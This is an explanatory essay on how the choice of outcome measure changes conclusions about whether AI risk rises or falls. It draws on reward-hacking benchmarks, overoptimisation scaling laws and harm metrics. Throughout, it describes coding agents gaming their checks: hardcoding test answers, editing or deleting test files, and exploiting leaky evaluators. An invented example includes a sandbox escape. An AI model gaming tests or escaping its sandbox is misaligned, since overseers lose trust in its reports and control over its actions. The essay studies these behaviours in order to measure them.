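# How the choice of outcome measure shapes claims that AI risk is rising or falling

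## Outcome variables and the freedom to choose them

AI safety researchers often ask whether AI risk rises or falls as systems become more capable, are trained harder or take on more complex tasks. An answer to that question is a risk trend claim. Researchers cannot observe risk directly, so in each study they choose an outcome variable, a quantity they measure as a stand-in for risk, such as how often a system cheats on its tasks or how much damage its mistakes do. One of these can rise while the other falls, so two careful researchers can study the same runs of the same system and reach opposite conclusions about whether risk went up or down.

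### The hypothesis under test

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) starts from the gap between what a designer wants and what the designer writes down. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't mention vases. This is a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes. This is reward hacking, an easy solution that satisfies the letter of the objective but perverts its intent. Amodei and colleagues expected both problems to matter more over time, because side effects are much more likely in a complex environment and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously.

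The general hypothesis is that harder optimisation in richer environments finds more unintended solutions, some of them harmful. The number of these solutions can be a poor measure of the harm they do, because an agent might find hundreds of new shortcuts that hurt nobody or a single one that causes a disaster.

Studies of the hypothesis also differ in what they vary. Some vary optimisation pressure, which is how hard training or search pushes a system towards a target. A study can raise it with more training steps or more reasoning before each answer. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small language models through fine-tuning on examples and then reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. One coding model's reward-hacking rate on a standard set of programming problems rose from 0.04 before fine-tuning to 0.41 after reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varied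 the tasks and kept the models fixed. Its hard variants had more steps, larger data and tighter budgets, but the same loopholes. Exploit rates rose for all seven models, including from 3.9% to 8.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from zero to 1.2% for the later Claude Opus 4.5. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on puzzle games with five levels of difficulty. Most models hacked more as the games got harder, though each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs.

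*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared many models on the same 154 programming problems and found no significant trend in hacking rate by release date. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose.

These findings are compatible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* explains its result by proposing that a model hacks when the exploit is easier to find than the honest solution. A harder task makes the honest solution harder to find but leaves the exploit unchanged. A more capable model finds the honest solution more easily, so its hacking rate on a fixed set of problems should fall, other things equal. Gabor and colleagues worry that hacking may not decline but move to harder tasks over time. "Risk rises" and "risk falls" can therefore both be true, because one claim tracks hacking as tasks get harder and the other as models get more capable. The remaining disagreement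 comes from which outcome is measured.

### One coding agent, three choices

Suppose a team trains a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, by rewarding it for passing a set of visible tests. The team saves versions after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 training steps and gives each version the same 1,000 tasks. The figures below are invented, and for simplicity, every cheating program passes the visible tests.

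| Result | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the visible tests | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Cheats among all attempts, by a judge's count | 50 (5%) | 90 (9%) | 80 (8%) |
| Cheats as a share of passing programs | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Runs in which the agent edits the test files | 30 | 20 | 5 |
| Runs in which the agent destroys a user's data | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Runs in which the agent breaks out of its sandbox | 0 | 0 | 1 |

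Did longer training make the agent riskier? Before anyone can answer, "risk" has to pass through a construct, a measure and a summary.

The construct is what the word "risk" is supposed to mean. If it means cheating, the judge's count rises between the first version and the last. If it means harm to users, destroyed data falls, since a better programmer makes fewer mistakes. If it means loss of control, the only relevant row is the one for the sandbox (the closed-off computer in which the agent is supposed to stay), which records a single event in 1,000 runs. That is a poor basis for a trend, although it is the event that would worry many safety researchers most.

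The measure is the instrument that detects the construct. The team could detect cheating with a second language model as judge, with tests hidden from the agent, or with a detector that flags any edit to the test files. In the invented data, the cheating rate measured by the edit detector falls steeply because the agent has learned subtler methods. The edit detector therefore has little construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures what it is taken to measure.

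Real detectors disagree in much the same way. Gabor and colleagues applied all three kinds to the same submissions and checked the flagged cases by hand:

- Hidden tests missed three programs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that exploited a pattern in the test data without solving the problem in general. They also flagged some honest programs that had overlooked an edge case.
- The edit detector flagged Google's Gemini agent for deleting a test file, apparently as tidying up, in runs where its solution was correct.
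- The judge models did best on clearly stated problems, although the comparison rests on only twelve confirmed cases.

Even with a perfect detector, the measured rate of reward hacking would depend on which behaviours count. Claude Code hardcoded test answers on 2.1% of the 145 clearly stated problems, and on another 20.7% it submitted heuristic solutions, partial methods that work for many of the tests but fail in general. Gabor and colleagues class the heuristics as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, because such a program might be a best effort. A stricter definition that included them would raise Claude Code's figure from 2.1% to 22.8%, and that of OpenAI's agent, Codex, from 0.7% to 1.4%.

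Different ways of summarizing the same detections can show opposite trends. After long training, the invented agent's cheating rises from 5% to 8% of attempts but falls from 25% to 10% of passing programs. Both measures count the same cheats, 50 before and 80 after, but the share of passing programs falls because the number of passing programs quadrupled while cheats grew by only 60%. A slope also depends on where it starts. The rate per attempt is up three points since the first version but down one point since the middle one. The maximum, meaning the worst single thing the agent did, is up if the sandbox escape counts as worst. A customer who receives only passing programs needs the share, which shows how likely such a program is to be a fake, while an operator who runs a million attempts and has to clean up afterwards needs the rate per attempt.

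*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a real experiment of almost this shape. It trained four open models for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on competitive programming tasks. The reward came from a "leaky" evaluator, and a strict evaluator served only for auditing. For *n* submissions *s* with test cases *C*, the two pass rates are

$$\rho_L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{leaky}}(s_j, C_j), \qquad \rho_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j E_{\text{strict}}(s_j, C_j).$$

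If every program that passes the strict evaluator also passes the leaky one, then $\rho_L - \rho_S$ is the rate of false successes per attempt, and $(\rho_L - \rho_S)/\rho_L$ is their share among apparent successes. If the strict evaluator rejects exactly the invented agent's cheats, the agent's pass rates under the leaky and strict evaluators go from 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.80 and 0.72. False successes per attempt then rise from 0.05 to 0.08, while their share among apparent successes falls from 25% to 10%. The experiment also recorded whether the models' written reasoning disclosed confirmed hacks, another outcome variable that could change differently from these two.

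Published studies also use different denominators. *Countdown-Code* reports exploit-like behaviour in 5–40% of solutions that pass the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues divide by all problems and warn against looking only at successes, because some attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem earlier. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as whether to collect more observations, which ones to exclude, and which measures to combine or transform. Researchers seldom make all of these decisions beforehand. Simmons and colleagues looked through roughly 30 articles and found that psychologists who discarded reaction times as "too fast" set the cut-off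 anywhere from 100 to 300 milliseconds, or at the fastest 2.5%. None of these cut-offs was wrong, so researchers could justify any of them after the fact.

"False-Positive Psychology" reported that students who heard the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their dates of birth, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a neutral tune, although a song cannot change a birth date. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the song had no effect, was .040, below the customary threshold of .05. The paper also printed a full account of the experiment, which showed that the difference was no longer statistically significant without an adjustment for the age of each student's father. The students had also reported how old they felt. On that outcome, which could equally pass for "age", the same song appeared to make people older rather than younger,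 though not significantly.

Simmons and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity about the right decision and the wish for a publishable result, not to malice. Their simulations showed that freedom to choose between outcome variables is enough by itself to increase the rate of false findings. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) later wrote that many researchers they knew, themselves included, readily admitted to having dropped outcome variables to reach significance, and that people considered this about as serious as jaywalking.

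*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) addresses researchers who run one analysis, report it, and hide nothing. Let *y* be the data and φ the full set of analysis choices, including the outcome variable. A researcher who fixes φ before seeing the data computes a test *T(y; φ)*, while one who fishes computes many tests and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead compute a single test *T(y; φ(y))*, in which the choices depend on the data. The forking paths are the other, equally reasonable analyses these researchers would have run if the data had been different.

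The coding team could do this without noticing. After seeing the results, it reasons that failed programs never reach a customer, so the share among passing programs is what matters, and it concludes that risk fell. Had the share risen and the rate fallen, the same team might have argued just as sensibly that every attempt has consequences for the operator, so the rate is what matters. Gelman and Loken cite a version of this from Humphreys and colleagues, in which a researcher with several reasonable measures infers, perhaps correctly, that the one with the significant result is the least noisy, but then mistakenly draws conclusions from that measure alone.

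Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who relies on p-values has to accept questions about analyses they never ran, because a p-value depends on what would have happened with other data. This argument doesn't apply to a study that reports rates without p-values, but its authors still chose which rate to report. Gelman and Loken also concede that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large, samples are large and measurement error is small. AI researchers can often get large samples, but for the coding agent, 100,000 tasks instead of 1,000 would only make it more certain that the rate rose and the share fell.

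### P-hacking, outcome switching and plain disagreement

Several different things can lie behind a convenient outcome variable, and they deserve different reactions.

*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) broadly defines p-hacking as anything a researcher does to turn a non-significant p-value into a significant one. The researcher keeps the same hypothesis but changes the analysis. If the coding team is convinced that cheating rises with training, and tries the judge, the hidden tests and the edit detector in turn until one gives p < .05, it has p-hacked.

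In hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing, researchers leave the data unchanged and alter the hypothesis to fit them. The team finds little on cheating, notices the sandbox escape, and writes an introduction that presents loss of control as the original question. Stefan and Schönbrodt acknowledge that the line between HARKing and p-hacking is blurred when researchers search through several outcome variables. The search can count as either, depending on how much the variables differ in meaning.

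Outcome switching means replacing, adding or dropping a study's main outcome after planning the study, without saying so. The term comes from clinical trials, where researchers name a primary outcome in advance, the one measure that will decide the study's question. If the coding team's plan named the judge's count and its paper leads with file edits without disclosing the change, the team has switched outcomes, regardless of the p-values. Without a written plan, nobody outside the team could tell whether it had switched.

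*Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 freedoms, three of which match the choices in the coding experiment fairly well. Researchers can choose another construct as the primary outcome, choose among several measures of the same construct, or try different ways to score the chosen measure. The list also includes vague hypotheses that name no direction, such as "Training affects safety", which every row of the invented table would confirm.

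Teams can disagree about definitions without having chosen them to suit their results. Before collecting any data, one team may decide that heuristic solutions are cheating and another that they are honest effort, and the two may then publish opposite trends from similar agents. Neither has done anything wrong, and no statistical correction will reconcile their findings, so they have to argue about what "cheating" should cover. The practical test for selection is whether a team would have kept its definition if the results had come out the other way, but readers can rarely tell that from the finished paper.

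### Choosing the runs is a different freedom

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choices researchers make when they experiment on AI systems, including which models to test, how to word the prompts, how much randomness to allow in the answers, how often to retry a failed run, and how to parse the output. The choice of outcome measure is also on the list, and it further multiplies the number of possible configurations. Trying another configuration takes seconds and costs pennies, while running another group of human participants takes substantial time and money, so researchers can try many configurations without leaving a record. A paper might present results for one model and never mention that its authors also tried two others.

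Choices of model, prompt and run determine which data exist, while the choice of outcome variable determines what a researcher measures in them. If a team kept the one prompt in fifteen that produced cheating, the effect will probably shrink when a second laboratory tries fresh prompts. But a second laboratory that copies a team's choice of the rate over the share will get the same upward trend every time, and its replication will seem to support the original claim.

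The judge model's instructions are a prompt, but they also determine what counts as cheating, so changing their wording changes the outcome variable. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software wrapped around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent safety effect or reverse one.

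## Measures of AI risk and when they point in opposite directions

Most outcome variables in AI safety research fall into seven families. In the table, an action is one step by an AI system, such as a command or a message, and a violation is an action that breaks a stated rule. The proxy objective is the score that training pushes up, and the true objective is what the designer wanted.

| Measure | Definition | Threat it suits |
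|---|---|---|
| Rate per action | Violations ÷ actions | Small harms that add up, and rules that must hold at every step |
| Probability of at least one violation per task | Tasks with a violation ÷ all tasks | Harms that a single violation can cause, such as a leaked password |
| Share of errors of one kind | Errors of that kind ÷ all errors | An unknown mix of failures, when a team must decide which to guard against first |
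| Gap between proxy and true objective | Proxy score − true score | Overseers who trust a score that no longer tracks what they want |
| Level of the true objective | True score | Systems that get worse for the people they serve |
| Expected harm | Rate × severity × exposure | Total damage across a population |
| Tail or worst case | A high percentile, the mean of the worst few per cent, or the maximum | Rare disasters that good average behaviour can't offset |

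### Longer tasks

Suppose each action breaks a rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a task takes *n* actions. The task stays clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the probability of at least one violation is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Now let an agent improve, so that its violations fall from 1% of actions to 0.5%, while the tasks people give it grow from 20 actions to 100. The probability per task rises from $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%, to $1-0.995^{100}$, or 39.4%. In general *P* rises whenever

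$$\frac{n_2}{n_1} > \frac{\ln(1-p_1)}{\ln(1-p_2)} \approx \frac{p_1}{p_2}.$$

Halving the rate therefore makes up for a doubling of task length, here to about 40 actions, and no more.

Whether the rise matters depends on how many tasks the agent does. With 10,000 actions, it can do 500 short tasks, of which about 91 contain a violation, or 100 long tasks, of which about 39 do. An operator with a fixed amount of work therefore sees fewer tasks with violations when the tasks are long, but a customer who orders a single task faces about twice the risk if it is a long one.

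The formula also assumes that violations are independent of each other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that long runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically off course. In the example, a rate of 0.5% over 100 actions means an average of half a violation per task. If violations come ten at a time in the few runs that derail, the probability that a task contains any violation falls from 18.2% to 5% instead of rising. Researchers who want this probability should count the tasks that contain violations, because they can't safely calculate it from the rate per action.

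A rate per action can miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. Each step is safe on its own, but together they leak data. Across 357 recorded runs of 40 tasks, agents on communication tasks had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps once they had reached even a mild state of risk. On technical tasks, the chance stayed below 5% from any state. *SafetyDrift* assumes that risk can only accumulate, so in its model every agent without a step limit reaches a violation with probability 1. A probability per task therefore means little unless the study states how long the task is.

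The probability per task is also incomplete, since it counts a task with one violation the same as a task with fifty. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, recommends reporting both measures. It describes step-level counts as best for debugging and for rules such as "never exfiltrate secrets", and suggests also reporting the number of steps before the first violation.

### Smooth trends that look sudden

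The same exponent is also at issue in an older dispute over the shape of a trend rather than its direction. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. If dangerous abilities are emergent in this sense, a larger model could acquire one without warning.

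Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) right with probability *q*, and an answer counts only if all *L* tokens are right. Accuracy is then about $q^L$, while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-q)$. For a ten-token answer:

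| Probability that a token is right | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole answer | 0.1% | 2.8% | 35% | 90% |
| Expected wrong tokens | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

Someone who plots accuracy sees almost nothing and then a leap. Someone who plots wrong tokens sees steady progress in the same outputs.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored the same outputs by counting token errors instead of measuring accuracy, the jump disappeared. When they kept accuracy but added test problems, even the small models performed above chance, which a shorter test had missed because it had too few problems to detect a very low success rate. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, and found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled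 emergent. They admit that token errors aren't independent, though assuming they are reproduces the published curves fairly well.

Several replies hold that some jumps remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance rose sharply once the loss fell below a threshold, whether measured by accuracy or by either of two continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and takes them as signs of a real reorganisation inside the model. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the claim that the abilities "evaporate" under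 another score.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the question also depends on what a score means for mastery of the task. This seems the most important reply for risk. A program that breaks into a server usually has to be right in every character, so the all-or-nothing score better reflects the threat. The smooth score is still the better early warning, because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still near zero.

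### Shares of a shrinking total

A model's error can be split into a systematic part, the mistake it makes on every attempt, and an inconsistent part, which varies between attempts. If the systematic part falls from 0.30 to 0.08 in a more capable model and the inconsistent part falls from 0.20 to 0.12, total error drops from 0.50 to 0.20, but the inconsistent part's share of that total rises from 40% to 60%.

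With *s* for the systematic part and *i* for the inconsistent part, the share $i/(s+i)$ rises exactly when

$$\frac{i_2}{i_1} > \frac{s_2}{s_1}.$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's total error that comes from inconsistency between repeated attempts. This share rises when error from inconsistency falls more slowly than other error, or grows faster, so it can rise whether the model is getting better or worse.

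A falling share can also be falsely reassuring. If the systematic part of the error grows from 0.30 to 0.33 while the inconsistent part doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, the systematic share falls from 60% to 45% even though systematic error has increased. Anyone who fears a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal should be more worried than before, but might conclude the opposite from the share alone. The share is still the right measure for a team that can add only one safeguard and wants to know which kind of failure will probably come next.

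### The gap, the level and the peak

In a well-documented case from optimisation research, several measures of one experiment support different conclusions. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is only a proxy for human judgement, so it is open to reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of humans to define the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences and then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model generated *n* answers and they kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning,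 they trained the language model itself to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model π and the starting model π₀:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

To compute it, one draws answers *y* from the optimised model, takes the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and averages. The result is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-*n* it equals $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000. Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward *R* against its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and found

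$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β the later decline. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-*n* and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results when they later tested it at 60,000.

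An example with invented numbers shows how the measures diverge. It uses the best-of-*n* curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, and sets the proxy score equal to *d* because the real proxy scores grew roughly in line with *d*.

| Distance *d* | Proxy score | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.20 |

The gap between the proxy score and answer quality widens from the start, even though the answers keep improving up to *d* = 2.5. Users, who never see the score, get equally good answers at *d* = 1 and *d* = 4, but the gap is sixteen times as large at *d* = 4. A company that uses the proxy score to decide on deployment would badly misjudge the system's quality at *d* = 4 and hardly misjudge it at *d* = 1.

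A widening gap between proxy score and true reward doesn't imply that true reward will fall. Gao and colleagues analyze a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average, so the gap grows without limit while the answers keep improving. The measured curves of true reward do turn down, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to answers far from anything in the proxy's training data.

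A different weakness of the true reward level is that somebody has to measure it. In this experiment the "truth" was another model's score, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't cover any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. They also didn't expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

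A developer can use the position of the peak to decide when to stop optimising, but that position depends on how optimisation pressure is measured. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, so it appears to improve and overoptimise more slowly when plotted against KL divergence. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with the larger gap but reaches the higher peak, so the initial gap and the best attainable level rank the methods in opposite order. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use KL divergence to compare different methods.

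They also tested whether a larger language model is riskier to optimise, by comparing models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. They had expected it to overoptimise sooner, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. The larger model therefore looks better when judged by its level of true reward, worse when judged by improvement, and about the same when judged by the gap or the peak. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), summarises the work as showing that the gap grows with optimisation strength, which is accurate but covers only the most alarming of the findings.

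Later experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the rise and fall but not the result on size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgments of summaries as the true objective. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better. In these methods the language model also serves as the reward model, so a larger one may be a better proxy.

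Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a pattern closer to what Gao and colleagues had expected. They trained story-writing models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against judge models. With judges that reason before giving a verdict, the largest writer reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter writer. With judges that give only a verdict, larger writers simply scored higher. In another comparison, the writer with the higher peak had the lower rating at the end of training. It was trained under a specially trained reasoning judge, and its rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At that same step, a writer trained under a judge without the special training was rated 542. The true objective was again a learned model, and a check with a different judge was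 inconclusive.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on data. In their theory the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where *M* is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, extra optimisation can't add much and may do damage. Their experiments raised *M* from 600 to 300,000, and the peak rewards fitted the predicted dependence on data well. Over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%. They tested best-of-*n* and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, not full training. If the law carries over, two laboratories could find different peaks for the same language model merely because one had collected more preferences.

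### Severity and exposure

Expected harm needs three quantities: the rate *r* of violations per action, the average severity *s* of a violation, and the exposure *e*, here the number of actions in a period. The total is $H = r\,s\,e$, and it rises whenever

$$\frac{s_2}{s_1}\cdot\frac{e_2}{e_1} > \frac{r_1}{r_2}.$$

Suppose the violation rate halves from 1% of actions to 0.5%, while use doubles from one million actions a month to two million. The expected number of violations stays at 10,000 a month. But if users now trust the system with larger jobs, so that the average violation costs 300 dollars instead of 100, expected harm triples from 1 million dollars a month to 3 million.

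Averages can hide the same reversal when different people face different risks. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores advice separately for how severe the potential harm is and how likely it is for a particular user. Advice to take on major debt, for example, is almost certain to harm someone with no income. Suppose an AI gives one piece of advice to each of 1,000 wealthy users, who lose $10 if it is bad, and 1,000 poor users, who lose $1,000. If the error rate falls from 3% to 1% for the wealthy and rises from 1% to 2% for the poor, the overall rate drops from 2% to 1.5%, but the total loss almost doubles, from $10,300 to $20,100.

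Few studies measure all three quantities. Research on attacks against language models relies heavily on the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that produce a harmful output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 87% used this rate and 30% did not define harm. Most of them used a dataset, classifier or judge prompt from elsewhere to determine what counted as success.

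A yes-or-no rate also leaves out severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) graded the actions of AI agents on a scale from level 0, no consequential action, to at least level 6. With a filter on the agent's tools, the attack success rate fell to zero, but one test episode (2%) still reached level 4 through another channel. Rate and severity can also fall together. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) measured both separately for a new style of safety training. Unsafe answers became rarer, and those that remained were less harmful.

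Severity is usually the least reliable factor in expected harm, because estimating it requires putting losses of money, privacy and life on one scale. Expected harm also treats a million losses of one dollar the same as a single loss of a million dollars. People who fear disasters usually want a measure that distinguishes between the two.

### Tails and extremes

Tail measures describe only a model's worst behaviour. *SHARP* (2026), a method for comparing the social harms of language models, borrows two from finance. Value at risk at the 95% level is the score that 95% of prompts do not exceed. Conditional value at risk is the average score among the worst 5%, so it also reflects how far scores rise beyond that point. The maximum is simpler, but it depends on the number of trials. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 trials and is nearly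 certain to appear in 10,000, so a model that is tested more tends to look worse.

Small tests, by contrast, can miss rare dangerous acts. If an act never occurs in 1,000 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Even at a rate of one harmful output per 10,000 queries, a service that answers a billion queries would produce 100,000 harmful outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds deliberately unsafe versions of a model, in which harmful outputs are common, and then corrects mathematically for the difference. This method can estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines rare, or tail, behavior jointly by the model, the metric and the range of prompts, so changing the metric or the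 prompts can change which model looks worse.

Even two tail measures can disagree. Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave 200 synthetic patient questions to three sizes of FLAN-T5, a family of language models from Google, and scored each answer by its risky phrases, such as instructions to stop a drug. The larger models had higher scores in the upper percentiles, while the smaller ones had fewer failures but occasionally more extreme ones. As a hypothetical example, if a large model scored 6 on 20 of 100 answers and 1 on the rest, and a small model scored 30 on one answer and 1 on the rest, the large model would have the higher 90th percentile but the small model would have the higher maximum.

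| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 95th percentile | 6 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst five | 6 | 6.8 |
| Maximum | 6 | 30 |

The large model is riskier by the mean and the percentile, but the small one is riskier by the two measures that include the single worst answer.

Doshi's separate categories of risky language also move in opposite directions. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of answers containing a prohibition fell from 27.5% to 7% to 3%, while the share containing an urgent instruction rose from 0.5% to 2% to 33.5%. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size, and the score's construct validity is doubtful because it matches keywords without checking whether the advice is right. For example, one question came from a patient with hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath, and a model that answers "go to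 the ER" receives one of the highest penalties on the list.

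## A study of model errors that was read both ways

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how extremely capable AI systems will fail. Such systems might consistently pursue a goal that nobody intended, the classic fear in AI alignment, or they might be a hot mess and make erratic mistakes that serve no goal. The researchers found that error-incoherence, their measure of the balance between the two, rises the longer a model reasons or acts. They concluded that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a misaligned goal.

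This result could reassure someone who fears a scheming AI but worry someone who wants an AI to run a power station. Someone else might care only that the larger models had less error overall.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's five authors, published the idea before the paper's data existed. His March 2023 blog post called it the hot mess theory of misalignment, which holds that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He had asked four people to list machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five other people ranked them by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. None of these people knew the hypothesis. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

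The experiments date from summer 2025, more than two years after the question about coherence became public, so the researchers did not try several metrics and keep a convenient one. Their choice was still open to challenge. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply to the 2023 post, proposed a different outcome variable, how much influence a system exerts on its environment, since a messy system with too much influence could still kill people.

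### Splitting an error in two

The systematic part of a model's error comes from its bias, the error of its average answer. The inconsistent part is its variance, the scatter of individual answers around that average:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

In textbooks, the scatter usually comes from retraining the model on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each trained model fixed. They varied the random sampling of its answers and, on some tasks, the worked examples in its prompt.

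On a multiple-choice question, each answer is a set of probabilities *f* over the options, and the target *y* puts probability 1 on the correct option. The average answer $\bar f$ is a geometric mean: take the average logarithm of each option's probability, undo the logarithm, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. The error then splits into two Kullback–Leibler divergences, the quantity that Gao and colleagues used to measure optimisation pressure:

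$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_c y_c\log f_c\Big] = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

The left side is the average cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the correct option gets less probability. The paper prints this equation twice, both times without the minus sign. As printed, the left side can never be positive, while the right side can never be negative. The error doesn't affect the split into bias and variance. If *Z* is the sum of the geometric means before rescaling, the variance equals −log *Z* and the bias equals the average cross-entropy plus log *Z*, so they add up to the average cross-entropy.

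Suppose a model answers a two-option question twice, first with probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and then with (0.2, 0.8), and the first option is correct. The geometric mean for each option is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}=0.4$. These sum to 0.8, so the rescaled average is (0.5, 0.5). With natural logarithms,

$$\text{bias}=-\ln 0.5=0.693,\qquad \text{variance}=-\ln 0.8=0.223,$$

and the total of 0.916 matches the average cross-entropy, $(-\ln 0.8-\ln 0.2)/2$. Error-incoherence is 0.223/0.916, or about 0.24. For a whole set of questions, the researchers divide the summed variance by the summed error, so the questions with the largest errors count most.

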